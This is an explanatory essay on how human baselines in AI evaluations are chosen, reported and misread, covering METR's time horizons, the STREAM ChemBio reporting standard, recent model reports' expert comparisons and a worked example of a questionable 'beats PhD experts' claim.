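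Getting three successful baselines for each of the 26 tasks would cost about $187,000 before bonuses, assuming that attempts take 12 hours, half of them succeed, and baseliners earn $100 an hour. That is more than METR had spent on baselines by the time of the original paper. Baselining a random sample of six or seven tasks would cost about a quarter as much. It could show whether the length estimates are too high or too low on average, which is the error that affects the trend, though it wouldn't give every task an accurate length.

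Even perfectly accurate human times would leave a large uncertainty, because people and models find different things difficult. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names in a search task with meaningless ones and made the instructions vaguer. Baseliners took 53 minutes instead of 24, yet o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions included an abbreviation that didn't match the report's file name, and o1 often searched for the abbreviation, found nothing and guessed.

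Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for this kind of mismatch across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimated the difficulty of tasks for AI from the systems' results instead of assuming, as METR does, that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

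Noise in the human times could contribute to the flat stretch, but METR found no clear sign that noise varies with task length, so noise should flatten the whole curve, not just this stretch. Something about the tasks themselves probably contributes too. Either way, some of the rapid growth in horizons as models passed through this range may not have required an equally large gain in ability.

The intervals for recent models are very wide even without baseline error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and had too few failures to set an upper limit.

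METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Its title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. This should help with the missing upper limit, but unless people have completed the new tasks, it also makes the results depend more on researchers' estimates.

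The update also includes more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks like these, the quality of the baseliners' and graders' judgement matters more than the baseliners' speed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, Naam argues that the main problem is the tasks. He compares METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Recruiting better baseliners wouldn't settle this disagreement, because Naam attributes the gap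 to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer, which much of the work inside these companies lacks.

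## Reporting who took part and checking a published baseline

An outsider can check a baseline for these errors only if the evaluator publishes enough about the people and the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* defines how much is enough for chemical and biological tests. It applies to model reports, also called system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Five of its 28 criteria concern baselines, and each has minimum requirements and further ones for full credit.

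| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications; for "experts", their field and their education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | A suitable statistic, such as the mean | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the evaluator motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems |
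| No human baseline | A reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the substitute is valid, and the main doubts about it |

These facts have to be in the model report itself, even if another organisation ran the baseline. They needn't take much room. An invented example in the standard covers 15 experts' degrees, fields, recruitment, scores, time limit and pay in about 300 words. The evaluator in the example discloses that 13 of the 15 were based in the US, and reports an average score of 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%.

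A poor baseline can still earn full credit. For example, an evaluator who tested three colleagues for ten minutes each could earn it by disclosing those details.

The standard accepts two main reasons for having no human baseline. A baseline may be impractical because of cost, law or safety, or it may be uninformative, for example because weaker models already score far above experts. The second reason depends on an earlier baseline, so a weak baseline can affect later evaluations. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it didn't run its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them. If those scores came from poorly matched people, Anthropic dropped the tests too early.

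### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write the standard. Their 2025 paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to three of the most detailed model reports of the time, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of the three partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, but each report met fewer on any single test. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of the 19 that applied, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

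OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores for it. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues compared Google's six results with published expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

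Their virology comparison is flawed, as they point out, because the experts had to find every correct statement in a list, while Gemini only had to choose one correct answer. On an early version of the test with one correct answer per question, o3 scored 59%, but it scored 44% when it had to find every correct statement. Comparing the 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would put o3's lead at 37 points instead of 22.

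### What newer reports disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with people on four biology tests. Astra refuses some dangerous questions, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | People | Human score for comparison | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
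| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of lab work | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Number not given | 80% (most common answer) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

This is more than Google disclosed about Gemini, but well short of full credit. OpenAI doesn't say how these people were recruited, what they were paid or what time limit they had. It also doesn't mention that each virologist answered only questions in their strongest areas, while Astra's score covers the whole test. The standard lists nearly the same case as an example of a difference to disclose.

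The omissions matter most for the smallest group. With 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. Even if the 12 were a random sample of their profession, the person with that score could be anywhere from about the 56th to the 93rd percentile (a 90% range). Such a sample would also have a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of falling entirely below the profession's 80th percentile, in which case no summary of the scores would reveal it.

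The unreported number of experts on the tacit-knowledge test is also a problem, because OpenAI treats the most common answer as the experts' answer. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority answer would be right on 84% of questions with five experts and 95% with 15. The experts' 80% score could therefore come from a few strong experts or many weaker ones.

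The result on that test depends on whether refusals count as correct. The percentages are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60. Counting refusals as correct is sensible when OpenAI is deciding how dangerous Astra might be, because it avoids underestimating the model. But it would be a poor basis for claiming that Astra beat the experts, who got no credit for questions they left unanswered.

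Anthropic's card includes a better-described baseline. On a task about designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, and the models had two hours of tool use. Anthropic compares models with the 75th percentile of participants and with the best participant. It makes no human comparison for a second version of the task, in which models could read earlier attempts, because the participants didn't have that help.

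Anthropic doesn't describe the degrees, pay or software of the 57 people in its human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics, the company that ran the task, has collected their results since 2018. Anthropic writes in its card that Dyno grades models with the rubric it uses for "human candidates", which suggests the task was a hiring test. Job candidates have a good reason to try hard, but those from 2018 would have had much older tools than the models did. Results by year would show whether the older tools affected people's scores.

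For the virology test, Anthropic reports an expert average of 0.221 but not the number of experts. The figure matches the average of the 36 virologists in OpenAI's card, so both companies are evidently relying on the same group. Anthropic uses the average as its baseline, while OpenAI uses the 80th percentile, so a model needs a higher score to be "above the expert baseline" at OpenAI. Both companies' models score well above either baseline.

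A claim to match experts can also depend on how the evaluator combines their answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) presents a set of problems in biological data analysis. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic called 76 problems "human-solvable" because at least one of up to five experts had solved each one. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on these.

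The panel as a whole scored 100% on the same problems by definition, but the average expert could have scored anywhere from 20%, if only one in five solved each problem, to 100%. Without results for each person, a reader can't tell whether Claude beat the typical expert. Similarly, SecureBio reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded "all expert human scores" on its knowledge tests, which could mean that it beat the experts' average on every test or that it beat every individual expert.

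### What the standard leaves out

If degrees and years of experience are weak predictors of skill, a report can meet every criterion in the first table without showing how skilled the baseliners were. The evaluator could help readers judge this by reporting how many candidates took a qualification task, how many passed, and how closely the task resembled the benchmark.

The standard also doesn't cover how many people the evaluator approached, or how many refused, failed the screening or dropped out. It cites as a model the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, which include a diagram that follows participants from recruitment to analysis. A report on a human baseline could include the same kind of diagram.

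Some papers already report some of this information. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) says that 424 people took part through Prolific and that the researchers excluded four for failing attention checks. Readers can work out from these counts that the exclusions hardly matter. If the other 420 averaged 60% and the four had scored zero, including them would lower the average only to 59.4%. The paper also says that participants could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so its baseline doesn't measure how well people perform unaided.

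*AwarenessBench* (2026) describes three groups of 12 "qualified" participants: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. Participants whose submissions passed the quality screens received $70. The number who failed matters because rejecting even two or three submissions from a group of 12 could noticeably change the average.

The standard also doesn't require evaluators to disclose who chose the questions people answered, or how. It only requires them to disclose that people answered some of the questions rather than all of them, if the difference is important. It also calls for summary statistics instead of individual results. A table of scores by person and question would let an outsider recalculate the average, count how many people beat the model, and check whether a few badly matched people were responsible for the result.

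### Privacy and secret questions

Publishing everything about each person would often identify them. The standard's hypothetical group has only two virologists, and one of its 15 experts has 28 years of experience. In a real study, colleagues could probably guess who that expert was and learn their score. People might refuse to take part if a poor result could be traced to them.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by publishing qualifications as group totals and scores under random labels, with no link between them. Readers then can't check whether experience predicted performance, but the evaluator could calculate that correlation privately and publish it with its uncertainty. This would be especially useful because there is so little first-hand evidence on the question. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends reporting whether participants gave informed consent. The consent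 form is the natural place to ask participants whether they agree to the release of their anonymous scores.

Keeping test questions secret is a weaker reason for withholding results. A table can show that person 7 got question 31 wrong without revealing the question itself. An evaluator could publish an old version of the qualification task and keep the current one private.

Evaluators can protect questions in other ways and still describe their baseliners. *Five Things* (2026), for example, reports that SecureBio keeps some question sets private and adds canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help show whether a test has leaked into a model's training data.

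When details really are sensitive, the standard lets the developer give them to an independent third party, which then vouches for them in the model report. This would also work for individual scores. The third party should state what it checked, since confirming that 12 people took part is much easier than confirming that they were well matched to the questions.

### One claim examined

Suppose a developer writes that "the model outperforms PhD experts (n = 12)" on 40 questions about virology experiments. The model scored 58% and the experts averaged 50%. The developer publishes nothing else, but the experts' individual scores were 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75%.

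Those scores already weaken the claim. Four of the 12 experts beat the model, and the 95% interval for the experts' average is about 40% to 60%, so the model's lead could be due to chance. Each row of this table adds a fact the developer might have left out.

| What the developer left out | Experts | Model | Does the standard ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five experts were virologists, and they scored 45, 60, 65, 70 and 75% | 63% | 58% | Yes |
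| Time ran out, and experts left an average of eight questions blank | 62.5% of those they answered | 58% | Yes |
| The model's score counts five refusals as correct | 50% | 45.5% | Yes |
| Experts answered only the 20 hardest questions | 50% | 46% on the same 20 | Yes, but not how the evaluator chose them |
| The four lowest scorers had failed a separate qualification task | 59% without them | 58% | No |
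| The evaluator approached 60 experts, and 48 declined | 58% if those 48 would have averaged 60% | 58% | No |

The first four facts reverse the result, and the last two turn it into a tie. A reader should probably start by asking about the experts' field and which questions they answered, because the developer can answer both in a sentence, and either answer could reverse the result without any change in how well people performed.

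The number of experts approached can also support the claim. If the evaluator had approached only 14, the whole group could have matched the model only if the two who declined had averaged 106%, which is impossible. If the 12 came from a leading virology institute, the model's result would be more impressive than the developer's sentence suggests. Missing facts therefore make the claim uncertain, but they don't show that it is false.

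Even a sound comparison would measure only how well the model and the people answered questions. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is running a working group on how to interpret biological evaluations. The project overview separates tests of what a model can do from tests of how much it improves people's performance, and notes that neither measures biological risk directly. If the first row of the table were true, the developer could accurately write: "On 40 virology questions, the model scored higher than eight of 12 PhD biologists but lower than four of the five virologists among them."
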